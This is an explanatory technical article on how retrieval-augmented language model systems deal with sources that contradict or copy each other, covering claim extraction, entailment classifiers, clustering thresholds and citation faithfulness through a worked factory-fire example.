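# How retrieval-augmented language models handle contradictory and repeated sources

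## What happens when a language model answers from sources that disagree?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds pieces of text relevant to a question, called passages, and adds them to a language model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Chatbots that search the web work this way, and so do office assistants that answer from a company's files. RAG exists because what a model learned in training, its prior knowledge (many papers call it parametric knowledge), can be wrong or out of date, and it includes nothing about events after training ended.

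But documents also contradict and copy each other, and the two problems are hard to separate. In a hypothetical example, someone asks how many people died in a factory fire, and the search returns six passages.

| Passage | Publisher | Wording | Origin of the death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | News agency, day 1 | "at least 30 killed" | The agency's own report |
| P2 | Newspaper | "at least 30 killed" | Reprint of P1 |
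| P3 | Newspaper | "at least 30 killed" | Reprint of P1 |
| P4 | Fire service, day 3 | "47 killed" | The fire service's own statement |
| P5 | Newspaper | "47 killed" | Report of P4 |
| P6 | Blog | "30 injured" | None given |

Three of the five passages on deaths give 30 and two give 47. Mistakenly including the 30 from P6 would make the count four to two. But P2 and P3 add no evidence to P1, and P5 adds none to P4, so the five passages have only two evidence roots. An evidence root is the observation, document or witness from which passages take their information. Each figure has one root, and the two do not conflict, because "at least 30" is a minimum and 47 is above it. A careful reader would answer 47 and might mention the lower early figure. Whether a RAG system does the same depends on how it gets from the passages to an answer.

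### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the developer guide to the company's search service, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. At those settings, nearly every sentence in a long file appears in two passages, so the passages contain repeated text even when no newspaper has copied another.

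An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, called the passage's embedding. Training pushes texts with related meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. When a question comes in, the same model embeds it too, and the search program compares the question's vector **u** with each passage's vector **v** by their cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

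The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so that only direction counts. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. In an example from OpenAI, the question is when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores only 28%, although it has the largest word overlap of the sentences compared.

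The highest-scoring passages go to the model, sometimes after a second program has improved their order. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the default is simply to paste the question and passages into one prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) start from a typical small system of this kind for PDF files. It cuts the files into passages of at most 1,000 characters, fetches the 20 nearest to the question, reorders them, and gives the top five to GPT-4o mini, which writes the answer.

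Every score in that sequence measures how well a passage fits the question, and no step checks whether the passages agree. All the fire passages could reach the model with high scores and no indication that three of them are the same text.

In newer systems, the model itself decides whether to search, how to word the query and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call this agentic RAG. A deep research agent may search dozens of times, reading many pages to write a long cited report. But Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArbGraph* that further searching often adds more inconsistency rather than more certainty.

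### Conflict between passages and conflict with prior knowledge

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for several things. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual division. In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts the model's prior knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the supplied text contradict each other. There is also intra-memory conflict, where a model answers the same question differently when it is reworded.

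This section is about conflict between passages. If the fire search had also returned a page stating that exactly 30 people died, that page and P4 could not both be right, whatever the model had learned in training. If every passage gave 47 but the model's training data had given 49, the conflict would be with prior knowledge, and comparing the passages would not reveal it.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) notes that most earlier work studied conflicts between a source and the model's prior knowledge. Those results only partly apply when sources contradict each other. Knowing that a model drops its prior knowledge when a passage contradicts it doesn't help much in predicting which of two conflicting passages it will follow.

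Training experiments suggest that handling conflicts between passages and handling conflicts with the model's prior knowledge are separate skills. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on a mixture of both kinds of conflict and compared several methods. On one benchmark, which scores overlap with the correct answer out of 100, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82 on conflicts between passages and 75 on conflicts with prior knowledge when trained with a method built for the first kind. With a method built for the second kind, it scored 75 and 78. Training on the two kinds one after the other did not help much either, because the model ended up better at whichever kind it had trained on last. Ma and colleagues reached 82 and 83 by tracking which kind was producing the weaker training signal and giving the model extra attempts at it.

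A deployed system can face both conflicts in a single question. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) picked 458 queries likely to provoke disagreement among search results and found differing answers for 297 of them.

### Two tools for comparing claims

To compare passages, a system must determine whether they are about the same thing and whether they agree. Embeddings are fairly good at identifying passages about the same thing but much worse at showing whether they agree. The embeddings of "30 killed" and "47 killed" lie close together, as Guan (2026) observes in *Attributable by Construction*, because the sentences differ only in the number.

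Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, tested this on 5,000 facts from the database Wikidata. For each fact they generated a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence, and embedded all of them with two public models. In the smaller model's space the three groups lay on top of each other. The larger model partly separated them, with a blurred border. A simple linear projection, trained for the purpose, separated the groups cleanly, which shows that the embeddings did contain the information needed to tell them apart. Cosine similarity on ordinary embeddings can therefore find candidates for comparison, but another method is needed to determine whether they agree.

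That something is usually an entailment classifier, a model that takes two texts in order and gives the pair one of three labels. The label is entailment if the truth of the first text guarantees the truth of the second. It is contradiction if the first rules the second out, and neutral if it does neither. (The literature also calls this task natural language inference, or NLI.) If all the statements concern the same fire and its final toll, the right labels are these:

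| First text | Second text | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| 47 killed | at least 30 killed | entailment |
| at least 30 killed | 47 killed | neutral |
| 47 killed | exactly 30 killed | contradiction |
| 47 killed | 30 injured | neutral |

The first two rows contain the same statements but get different labels because their order differs. Two claims mean the same thing only if each entails the other. "47 killed" and "at least 30 killed" don't meet that condition, but they don't contradict each other either, so a system should keep them as two compatible claims. The third row shows that dropping "at least" and reading the number as exact creates a contradiction that was not in the sources.

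Entailment classifiers make mistakes, but the two-way entailment test still made merges more precise in Guan's system. Merging claims on embedding similarity alone cut precision, measured over pairs of claims, from 90% to 71%.

### One generation or separate steps

In the simplest design, the model receives all six fire passages and writes an answer in a single generation. Any weighing of 30 against 47 happens during that generation. Niu and colleagues object that writing and weighing evidence are different jobs. A model produces text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. A claim that is prominent or merely plausible can appear early in the answer, and the rest then builds on it.

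Some evidence suggests that language models handle disagreeing sources badly. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested seven models, and all favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the input. It also found traces of the conflict in the models' internal activations, so their poor handling of it is not simply a failure to detect it. *ConflictScore* (2026) gives an example of an answer that commits to a claim that one retrieved document supports and five contradict.

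Contradictory sources can also make a model answer fewer questions correctly, even when it rarely repeats the false information. Zahweh and colleagues uploaded original documents alongside revised copies in which a wrong name or value replaced the answers to 200 questions. GPT-4o mini repeated the wrong value for only about 3% of those questions. But in one configuration, the share it answered correctly fell from 62.5% to 51.0%, and the share it declined to answer rose from 32.0% to 42.5%.

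In the other design, the system weighs conflicting claims in separate steps before it writes anything. Niu and colleagues call their version "arbitrate-first, generate-later", where arbitration means deciding which of the conflicting claims to assert, or whether to report the disagreement instead. CAMS, Guan's system for summarising several documents, also works this way. It would process the fire passages roughly as follows.

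1. A language model splits each passage into claims, single statements that make sense outside their passage, and copies out the words that support each one. Ordinary string matching then locates those words in the source.
2. Claims with similar embeddings form groups, and two-way entailment confirms each merge. P1, P2 and P3 become one claim with three passages attached, and P4 and P5 become another.
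3. The entailment classifier looks for contradictions among similar claims that stayed apart, and among claims that share a name or a number. The second rule would bring in P6 with its 30.
4. A selection step picks the claims worth reporting, and the model writes only from those, ending every sentence with the identifiers of the claims behind it.
5. A last check compares each sentence with the source text it cites and repairs or drops the ones that fail.

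*EvidentialRAG* (2026) divides the work differently. A small model, Llama-3-8B, extracts the answer from each passage, puts dates, numbers and names into a standard format, and scores the evidence, while the larger Llama-3-70B writes the response. A passage that contains no answer, such as P6, should score close to zero.

CAMS doesn't count independent sources. It treats the number of documents behind a claim as a sign of importance, so the two reprints would move "at least 30" up the list. Niu and colleagues merge paraphrases so that repetition isn't mistaken for corroboration. But merging only partly solves the problem, because the merged claim still has three publishers attached to it, and someone has to trace them back to one agency to see that they are a single source.

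Guan tested CAMS on 245 news stories with known disagreements and found that it reported both sides, each with its source, for 61% of the conflicts. The same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so for 18% when it wrote the summary in a single generation, and it typically gave one consensus value. The separate steps probably don't explain the whole gap, because CAMS has a fixed rule to show both sides, whereas the single-generation system, as Guan describes it, was told to summarise with citations. Cattan and colleagues found that simply prompting models to reason about possible conflicts improved their answers substantially, so a better prompt might close part of the gap. CAMS also costs about eight times as much per summary.

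### What an outsider can check

From a single generation, an outsider can see only the answer, the citations and, at best, the passages given to the model. The citations may not show how the model reached its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones, which people tend to confuse. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to produce that statement. For example, a model can answer from prior knowledge that the capital of Germany is Berlin, then cite any passage that agrees. That citation is correct but misleading about where the answer came from.

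Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model's citation can change even when its answer does not. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the input. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of cited statements had their citations move to the text with the pasted words, as did 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. The experiment measures how easily pasted words can move citations, which is not quite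 the same as how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Still, if pasting four words elsewhere can move a citation, that citation is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

For the fire question, the single-generation answer might read "47 people died", with a citation to P5. This answer is correct and supported, but it doesn't mention the three passages that gave another figure or give any reason for setting them aside.

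Separate steps leave records that let an outsider read the list of claims, see which passages the system merged, and look up the pairs it labelled as contradictions. The extended system of Zahweh and colleagues, which adds conflict checks around an ordinary single generation, shows the user both texts and the checking model's reasons, and logs each conflict and how the user resolved it. CAMS links every sentence through a stored table to exact words in a source, even when every model in the system performs badly. Annotators needed 9 seconds to check each CAMS claim, compared with 31 seconds for the single-generation summaries with passage-level citations.

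Guan cautions that the guarantee only brings the reader to a specific piece of text, which may not support the sentence. The extraction may have misread the passage or filled in the wrong date, the merge may have joined claims that differ, and the final check may be wrong. But these errors can be traced to the step that caused them. If the fire summary reported a false contradiction between 30 and 47 killed, someone could open the list of claims, compare "30 killed" with the quotation "at least 30 killed", and see that the mistake happened when the system first turned the passage into claims.

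## How is a passage turned into separate claims?

After a system extracts claims from its passages, the later steps mostly compare those claims without rereading the passages, so a word dropped during extraction is hard to recover.

The method comes from work on grading long answers. *FActScore* (2023) splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, because a single sentence can contain both true and false information. It then scores the answer by the share of these facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes, the score assumes that pieces of information in the knowledge source never conflict or overlap. Comparing sources requires dropping that assumption and extracting claims from the sources themselves.

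A fact taken out of its paragraph may no longer show who or what it is about. Later work therefore added decontextualisation, rewriting a claim so that it makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports that extractors differ in what they restore. Among three extractors from 2024, SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the company", Molecular Facts concentrates on telling similar names apart, and VeriScore keeps times and places.

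Most current systems extract claims by prompting a general language model. *MaxIM* (2026) uses a single prompt to instruct Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write complete sentences with one fact each, use nouns instead of pronouns, and leave nothing out. Another model then checks whether the source entails the claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify claims in one pass, because using separate calls for these steps can take more than 100 seconds per answer.

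### The steps, shown on two passages

Suppose P1, which the news agency published on Monday 2 March 2026, reads: "A dark day for the town. At least 30 killed here today as fire swept the Hartwell factory." P4, from the fire service on Wednesday, reads: "Our thoughts are with the families. 47 killed in Monday's fire, and crews have finished searching the building."

The extractor first selects the sentences that make checkable claims, so here it drops the opening sentence of each passage. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all of them on GPT-4o. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, and they produced claims from more than 90% of such sentences. VeriScore was much stricter but missed 44% of the checkable information. Metropolitansky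 and Larson's own extractor, Claimify, has a separate selection step and missed 12%. When sources disagree, an omission can hide the disagreement. If the extractor takes no claims from P4, none of the extracted claims will contradict "at least 30".

Next, the extractor splits the sentences. P1 yields one claim about deaths and one about the fire's location, and P4 yields one about deaths and one about the search. Some sentences can be split in more than one way. For example, a text that credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. Claimify resolves such ambiguities before splitting. It checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, and discards the whole sentence if they wouldn't.

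The extractor also has to resolve words that depend on context, such as "here" and "today" in P1 and "Monday" and "the building" in P4. The factory's name may be in a neighbouring passage and the date only in the page's metadata, so the extractor needs access to both. Suppose the newspaper behind P2 reprinted P1 on Tuesday without changing "today". An extractor that used P2's publication date would put the fire on Tuesday, and the system would record two fires with at least 30 deaths each. Claimify puts inferred details in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that later steps can treat them as less reliable.

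A claim must also keep its qualifiers, the words that limit when, where or how far it holds. In *TriQua*, Liu and colleagues store a core statement of subject, relation and object, and attach each qualifier to it separately. Their example gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. A checker can mark the year as wrong and still accept the population. VeriScore puts the population and its qualifiers in one sentence, so a wrong year makes the entire claim wrong. An extractor that produces only bare triples puts the year and the exclusion in separate triples, so the population triple lacks both.

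Finally, the extractor stores a pointer to the source text. CAMS uses the quotation matching described earlier because language models miscount positions when asked for them directly. With Claude Opus 4.8, Guan found that 88% of quotations matched the source exactly and another 9% matched with small differences. CAMS dropped the remaining 3%. It matched about 4% of quotations to the wrong part of the document, where the same words also occurred. With the older Llama-3.1-70B, the total share that matched fell from 97% to roughly 90%.

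For the two death tolls, the finished records would look like this:

| | From P1 | From P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Hartwell factory fire of 2 March 2026 killed at least 30 people. | The Hartwell factory fire of 2 March 2026 killed 47 people. |
| Date of statement | 2 March 2026 | 4 March 2026 |
| Stated by | News agency | Fire service |
| Source text | "At least 30 killed here today" | "47 killed in Monday's fire" |

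An extractor should not correct what it reads, because a correction can erase a conflict between sources before anyone sees it. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) use Llama 3.1 70B to extract claims from hospital records. Software first splits each note into pieces of at most 128 tokens, using embeddings to find where the subject changes. One prompt asks whether a piece contains any claim, and a second asks for a full list of claims, each with a subject, object and predicate and no ambiguous references. Chung and colleagues also instruct the model to add no prior knowledge and to take the text at face value. In their worked example, the text gives 1968 as the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize, and the model's output keeps that date, although the prize was actually for 1921.

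### How often extraction goes wrong

Extraction helps with messy text. In hospital summaries written by doctors, Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of sentences could not be judged true or false, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. Among extracted claims, the share was 0.4%.

Being checkable is only a minimum requirement, though, and the results depend on what researchers test. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the source text entailed between 89% and 99% of the claims, depending on the extractor. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each claim with as much of its context as possible, searched for evidence on the original and rewritten versions, and compared the verdicts. Using Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims. Some of those differences may have arisen because the two searches found different pages.

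A claim can pass the entailment test and still leave out important context. In one example, John Smith appears on a podcast about electric vehicles and argues for government regulation. The extracted claim is that he supports government regulations, which the source entails, but the claim no longer mentions electric vehicles. A search might also find him opposing regulation of AI, and a system would then report a conflict where there is none. Removing a limit from a claim often leaves a weaker claim that still follows from the source, so checking entailment from source to claim won't reliably detect the missing context.

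Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose separate system is also called *VeriFact*, checked extracted facts for missing context. Four annotators read 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition. One example was the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, without the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. In a second set, chosen because it contained many such problems, people repaired the incomplete facts and the researchers checked them again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired facts, generally from "supported" to a worse verdict.

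Newer models still have the problem. In Guan's tests with Claude Opus 4.8, the quotation supported 90% of claims, and 12% of claims had a decontextualisation error, such as a wrong name, time or place. These rates come from different texts and definitions, so they don't show which extractor is best.

### How large should a claim be?

Splitting a passage into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim for each state, and then further into claims such as "California exists".

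A checking model can miss a partial disagreement when a claim is too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when an extractor did not split a statement with several parts, the checking model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them. If P4's sentence about the deaths and the search were not split, a report of 47 deaths with the search still going on might wrongly count as full agreement or full contradiction.

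Small claims can lose the condition or cause that made them true, as the gold price did. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, studied this in medical answers. They took 276 entries that other researchers had already split into 5,755 atomic claims, and six annotators regrouped these into 2,524 larger units, called snippets. For each claim, the annotators asked whether someone who read only that claim could check it. When in doubt they kept claims separate, because a later reviewer can join two claims more easily than undo a bad merge. The rules cover six patterns:

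| Pattern | Decision | Example | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several properties of one subject | Merge | "The factors include the individual's age" needs the claim that a safe dose of Advil depends on several factors. | 1,008 |
| Cause or condition | Merge | A negative hepatitis A test doesn't rule out a past infection, because the antibodies may no longer be detectable. | 225 |
| Conclusion and its grounds | Merge | "Option B is the correct answer" needs the claim that names the treatment. | 321 |
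| Complete fact | Keep separate | A platelet count of 119,000 is normal. (This is false, but a reader can check it alone.) | 617 |
| Change of subject | Keep separate | The text moves from a drug's composition to the risk of overdose. | 39 |
| Different facts about one subject | Keep separate | A false statement about a drug stays apart from the true ones around it. | 314 |

Iqbal and colleagues then had six models label the units true or false, one at a time. They scored the models on false statements with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of false statements a model caught with the share of its "false" labels that were correct. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.32 with atomic claims to 0.43 with snippets. All six models improved, but the gain was statistically clear only for the four strongest. Among the merged patterns, scores rose most for causes and conditions.

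Snippets are also worded more clearly than the original claims, so the researchers tested the effect of wording separately by rewriting each atomic claim without merging any. Rewording alone produced about a quarter of the gain on the merged patterns, so grouping accounts for the rest.

When software extracted and grouped the atomic claims, only GPT-5.4 clearly gained from merging, and four of the other five models did worse than with atomic claims. When the models could also read the question and the full answer, GPT-5.4 did about equally well with merged and atomic claims, and GPT-4o did better with atomic claims. Much of what merging restores therefore seems to be context that a capable model can also get from the surrounding text.

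Large units can hide partial disagreement between sources, so small claims that keep their qualifiers and a pointer to the original text look like the better choice for comparing sources. However, *MedSNIP* tested only the checking of single answers.

### How extraction errors create false conflicts and false agreement

The simplest error is to drop a limiting word. Dropping "at least" from P1 creates the false contradiction with P4 already described, and also makes P1 appear to confirm any page that gives exactly 30. Similarly, a report might find that a drug shrank tumours in mice. Without "in mice", the claim conflicts with a trial that found no effect in patients, although both results can be right, and it seems to support an advertisement promising that the drug works in people. *CREDENCE* (2026) includes a criterion that every entity in a sentence must appear in some extracted claim,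 but a check of that kind would not detect a missing "at least".

Dropping "according to" from a claim removes the record of where it came from. Suppose two newspapers write that, according to the factory's owner, the exits were open. If both claims are shortened to "the exits were open", the two newspapers appear to vouch for the fact themselves, and the system can't tell that both got it from the owner.

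An allegation can turn into an assertion in the same way. One newspaper accurately reports a union official's accusation that managers locked the exits, and another accurately reports the managers' denial. If the extracted claims omit the speakers, the two newspapers seem to contradict each other, and the accusation could also be mistaken for independent support of an inspector's finding. Extraction prompts can make this more likely. Chung and colleagues' definition of an atomic claim explicitly includes hypotheses posed by the text, so an extractor may list a doctor's suspicion beside confirmed diagnoses, with only the wording to distinguish them.

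If the extractor misidentifies what a phrase refers to, the claim is about the wrong thing. If an article on the Hartwell fire mentions an earlier fire that killed 12 people elsewhere, and the extractor takes "that fire" to mean Hartwell, the 12 deaths will conflict with the 47 reported for Hartwell. The error can also create false agreement. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If it is shortened to a claim that Miller is an architect, a page about a man of the same name who designs buildings will seem to support it.

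Sometimes the extractor produces a claim that is not in the passage. In a manual check reported in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), 3 of 50 sets of claims from a small trained extractor contained an invented claim. The entailment classifier labelled such claims neutral, so a system can filter them out. Chung and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a hospital summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The extractor produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which that test cannot show. A system comparing records could count this claim as further evidence against the infection, or as a conflict with a note recording that diagnosis. An entailment check might well pass the claim, because the sentence in the summary can be read that way.

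## When do two claims say the same thing?

Once a system has a list of claims from each passage, it needs to find the ones that repeat each other. The usual test, described earlier, is whether each claim entails the other. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting invented answers about images, groups a model's repeated answers this way.

Two claims can share a topic or have similar wording and still fail this test. A claim about the deaths at Hartwell and a claim about its fire exits concern the same fire, but neither repeats the other. One-way entailment is easier to confuse with sameness, because a reader who knows that 47 people died learns nothing from "at least 30 killed". Merging those two claims would cite the news agency behind P1 for 47 deaths, a number it never reported.

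*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) grades these relations on a scale. To test whether a research proposal is new, GPT-4o mini rates how fully an earlier paper's claim covers the proposed one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage), with 2 meaning that they share only a topic. A 5 in one direction is enough for this test, because an idea isn't new if an earlier paper contains it along with other things. Merging two claims would require a 5 in both directions.

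Fact-checkers can use a looser standard for matching claims. *Claim2Vec* (2026) groups claims that a fact-checker can verify together. "30 killed" and "47 killed" could belong in one such group, because the same official count would settle both, but a system that compares sources has to treat them as different claims.

### The usual procedure

CAMS, Guan's summarising system, starts with embeddings because testing every pair of claims for entailment would take too long. It extracts about 21 claims from each news article, so ten articles would yield about 210 claims and 43,890 ordered pairs. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the variety of claims that language models make, uses embeddings to find each claim's nearest neighbours and tests the claim only against those. With ten neighbours each, 210 claims would need 4,200 tests in both directions.

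CAMS embeds the claims with a public model called gte-large and clusters them by average linkage. Every claim starts as its own cluster. At each step, the software finds the two clusters *A* and *B* whose members are most similar on average,

sim(*A*, *B*) = (1 / |*A*||*B*|) Σ cos(**a**, **b**), summed over every **a** in *A* and **b** in *B*

and joins them. It stops when no two clusters reach a threshold, which Guan set at 0.82. An entailment classifier also has to confirm each merge in both directions.

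A merged claim keeps the source pointers of all the claims that were combined into it. In one of Guan's examples, three articles on a drug recall say that the FDA, the US drug regulator, put the recall in Class I. CAMS merged these statements into one claim supported by three exact quotations. It kept two other claims separate, one that the impurity came from an outside solvent supplier and one that investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio.

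The system also has to word the merged claim. One of the three articles adds that Class I is the FDA's most severe tier. If the merged claim included that detail, two of its three citations would not support it. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), which catalogues claims about US elections and FIFA, people review every cluster and write a claim no more specific than its members support.

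### A loose and a strict threshold

Suppose the extractor produces these claims from the fire passages:

- P1, P2 and P3: "The Hartwell factory fire of 2 March 2026 killed at least 30 people."
- P4: "The Hartwell factory fire of 2 March 2026 killed 47 people."
- P5: "Forty-seven people lost their lives in the blaze at the Hartwell plant on 2 March 2026."
- P6: "The Hartwell factory fire of 2 March 2026 injured 30 people."

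An embedding model might then give the following similarities. The numbers are invented, and P2 and P3 have the same scores as P1.

| Pair | Similarity | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P4 | 0.93 | No, only P4 entails P1 |
| P1 and P6 | 0.91 | No |
| P4 and P5 | 0.90 | Yes |
| P4 and P6 | 0.88 | No |
| P1 and P5 | 0.85 | No, only P5 entails P1 |
| P5 and P6 | 0.82 | No |

The highest score belongs to a pair that should stay apart, because P1 and P4 use nearly the same words. P4 and P5 make the same claim in different words and score lower. Any threshold low enough to join P4 with P5 will therefore join P4 with P1 first. Average linkage would give these results:

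| Threshold | Similarity alone | With two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (loose) | All six together | P1–P3, P4–P5, P6 |
| 0.88 | P1–P4 with P6, and P5 alone | P1–P3, P4–P5, P6 |
| 0.95 (strict) | P1–P3, P4, P5, P6 | P1–P3, P4, P5, P6 |

Similarity alone falsely merges all the claims at the loose threshold and falsely splits P4 from P5 at the strict one. The middle threshold produces both errors. P4 joins the "at least 30" claims, followed by P6. P5 is then left out, even though it matches P4, because its average similarity to the group is only 0.85.

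The entailment check fixes the first two rows but can't fix the third. It tests only the merges that the clustering step proposes, and at a threshold of 0.95 that step never proposes merging P4 and P5. This is a good reason to set the threshold fairly low and use the entailment check to reject the bad merges.

Researchers set similarity thresholds in different ways. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) uses 0.85, a cautious value chosen without testing others. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* tuned its thresholds with 197 human judgements of whether two claims were equivalent, but reviewers still had to move misplaced claims, split clusters that were too broad and merge duplicate ones. *Claim2Vec* automatically picks the threshold that gives the most compact and best separated clusters. This needs no human labels, but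 a compact cluster can still contain claims with different figures, such as 30 and 47. Similarity scores also vary between embedding models, so a threshold that works for one may be too loose for another.

### How accurate is merging?

Guan tested CAMS's merging on 100 news topics for which people had already matched the equivalent statements. Pairwise precision is the share of merged pairs that are equivalent, and pairwise recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the system merges.

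| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| With the entailment check | 90% | 78% |
| Without it | 71% | 73% |

Reported recall is higher with the check, which is odd because a check that only rejects merges should miss more true pairs, and Guan describes a small loss of this kind. The fire example at 0.88 shows how recall could rise. Without the check, P4 joins the wrong group and P5 loses its match.

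CAMS has a reported false-split rate of 21% and a false-merge rate of 3%. Merging still improved its citations. For statements that at least two articles support, CAMS recovered the supporting sources 64% of the time with merging and 31% without it. These results are for English news, and Guan did not compare CAMS with an existing matcher trained for the same task.

### Chains of matches

If claim A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Similarity doesn't carry over in this way, and neither do the labels of a classifier that makes mistakes. Consider three more claims about the fire:

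- 47 people died in the Hartwell fire.
- 47 people working at Hartwell died in the fire.
- 47 Hartwell employees died in the fire.

Each claim is close to the next, but the first and last differ. If one of the dead was a visitor or an outside contractor, the first could be true and the last false. Suppose neighbouring claims have a similarity of 0.90, the first and last have a similarity of 0.70, and the threshold is 0.85. A system that links claims in chains groups all three, because each neighbouring pair is above the threshold. Average linkage joins two neighbours and then compares the remaining claim with both. Its similarities to them, 0.90 and 0.70, average 0.80, so it stays out of the group.

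Following chains is common because it is simple and fast. *HEDGE* does it after its entailment test, and the semiconductor system does it using similarity alone. *From Conceptual EneMonIE to an Executable Backend* (2026), which groups whole energy news documents, warns that its chains can join documents whose similarity to each other is below the threshold.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a claim joins a cluster if it passes the two-way test with at least one member, so the method needs a further step to break up large clusters. Two annotators then rated clusters from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44 over 100 examples. People evidently don't always agree on what makes a good cluster, which limits how precisely anyone can measure merging.

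### Prompts, word matching and stricter rules

A language model can also compare two whole lists of claims in one call. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that checks scientific answers against simulators. A model, usually GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers each question five times, and the system merges the claims from all five answers. To do so, it gives a language model an existing list and a new one, with instructions to identify the new claims that the existing list already covers. Matching claims should be equivalent in meaning, so "turns up" matches "goes up" but not "turns down".

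Coverage is a different standard from equivalence, since "47 killed" covers "at least 30 killed" without being equivalent to it. A model that went by coverage would drop "at least 30 killed" if "47 killed" was already on the list, but keep both if "at least 30 killed" came first. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the merges are right, and their error analysis of about 21,000 claims has no category for merging.

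Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, give some idea of how well prompting works for removing duplicates. They had Claude write claims about novels and then remove the duplicates, and they checked samples of what remained. Duplicates still made up 17.3% of 52 claims written from full books and 3.0% of 66 claims written from summaries and chapter outlines. Claude had missed them because they were worded differently.

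However, whether some of those pairs count as duplicates depends on the definition. In one pair, both claims say that Dorian Gray's rejection of Sibyl Vane led to her suicide and the first change in his portrait. One adds that he went to the opera the next night, and the other adds a murder years later. Neither claim entails the other, so a two-way entailment test would correctly treat them as different claims. If the system first split them into smaller claims, it could merge the shared part and keep the rest.

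Word matching takes less computation than embeddings or prompts. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, which uses Gemini 3 Flash to extract claims from medical abstracts. SCEPTER represents each claim by its words, giving more weight to words that few claims contain (a method called TF-IDF), and treats two claims as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. Among duplicates, it keeps the wording of the highest-scoring claim and attaches the sources of the others.

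Bâra and Oprea argue that word matching suits claims that one model wrote from one prompt, since the vocabulary stays consistent. But "reduces mortality" and "improves survival" have no words in common, while contradictory claims can share nearly all of theirs. "The Hartwell factory fire of 2 March 2026 killed 47 people" shares 10 of its 11 words with a version that says 30, so the two score 0.91 if every word has equal weight. TF-IDF would give the numbers more weight and lower that score, by an amount that depends on the other claims. Over 150 cases, SCEPTER found an average of 4 duplicates among 69 claims. Without a measure of accuracy, we can't tell whether duplicates were rare or the method missed many.

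Software can catch changed numbers by comparing them separately from the surrounding text. *Arya Forge* (2026), a tool for cleaning financial training data, discards a near-duplicate only if its financial figures match in value and order. A similar rule would treat 30 deaths and 47 deaths as different claims. It would also treat "47" and "forty-seven" as different unless the software converted them to one format, and it wouldn't distinguish 30 killed from 30 injured.

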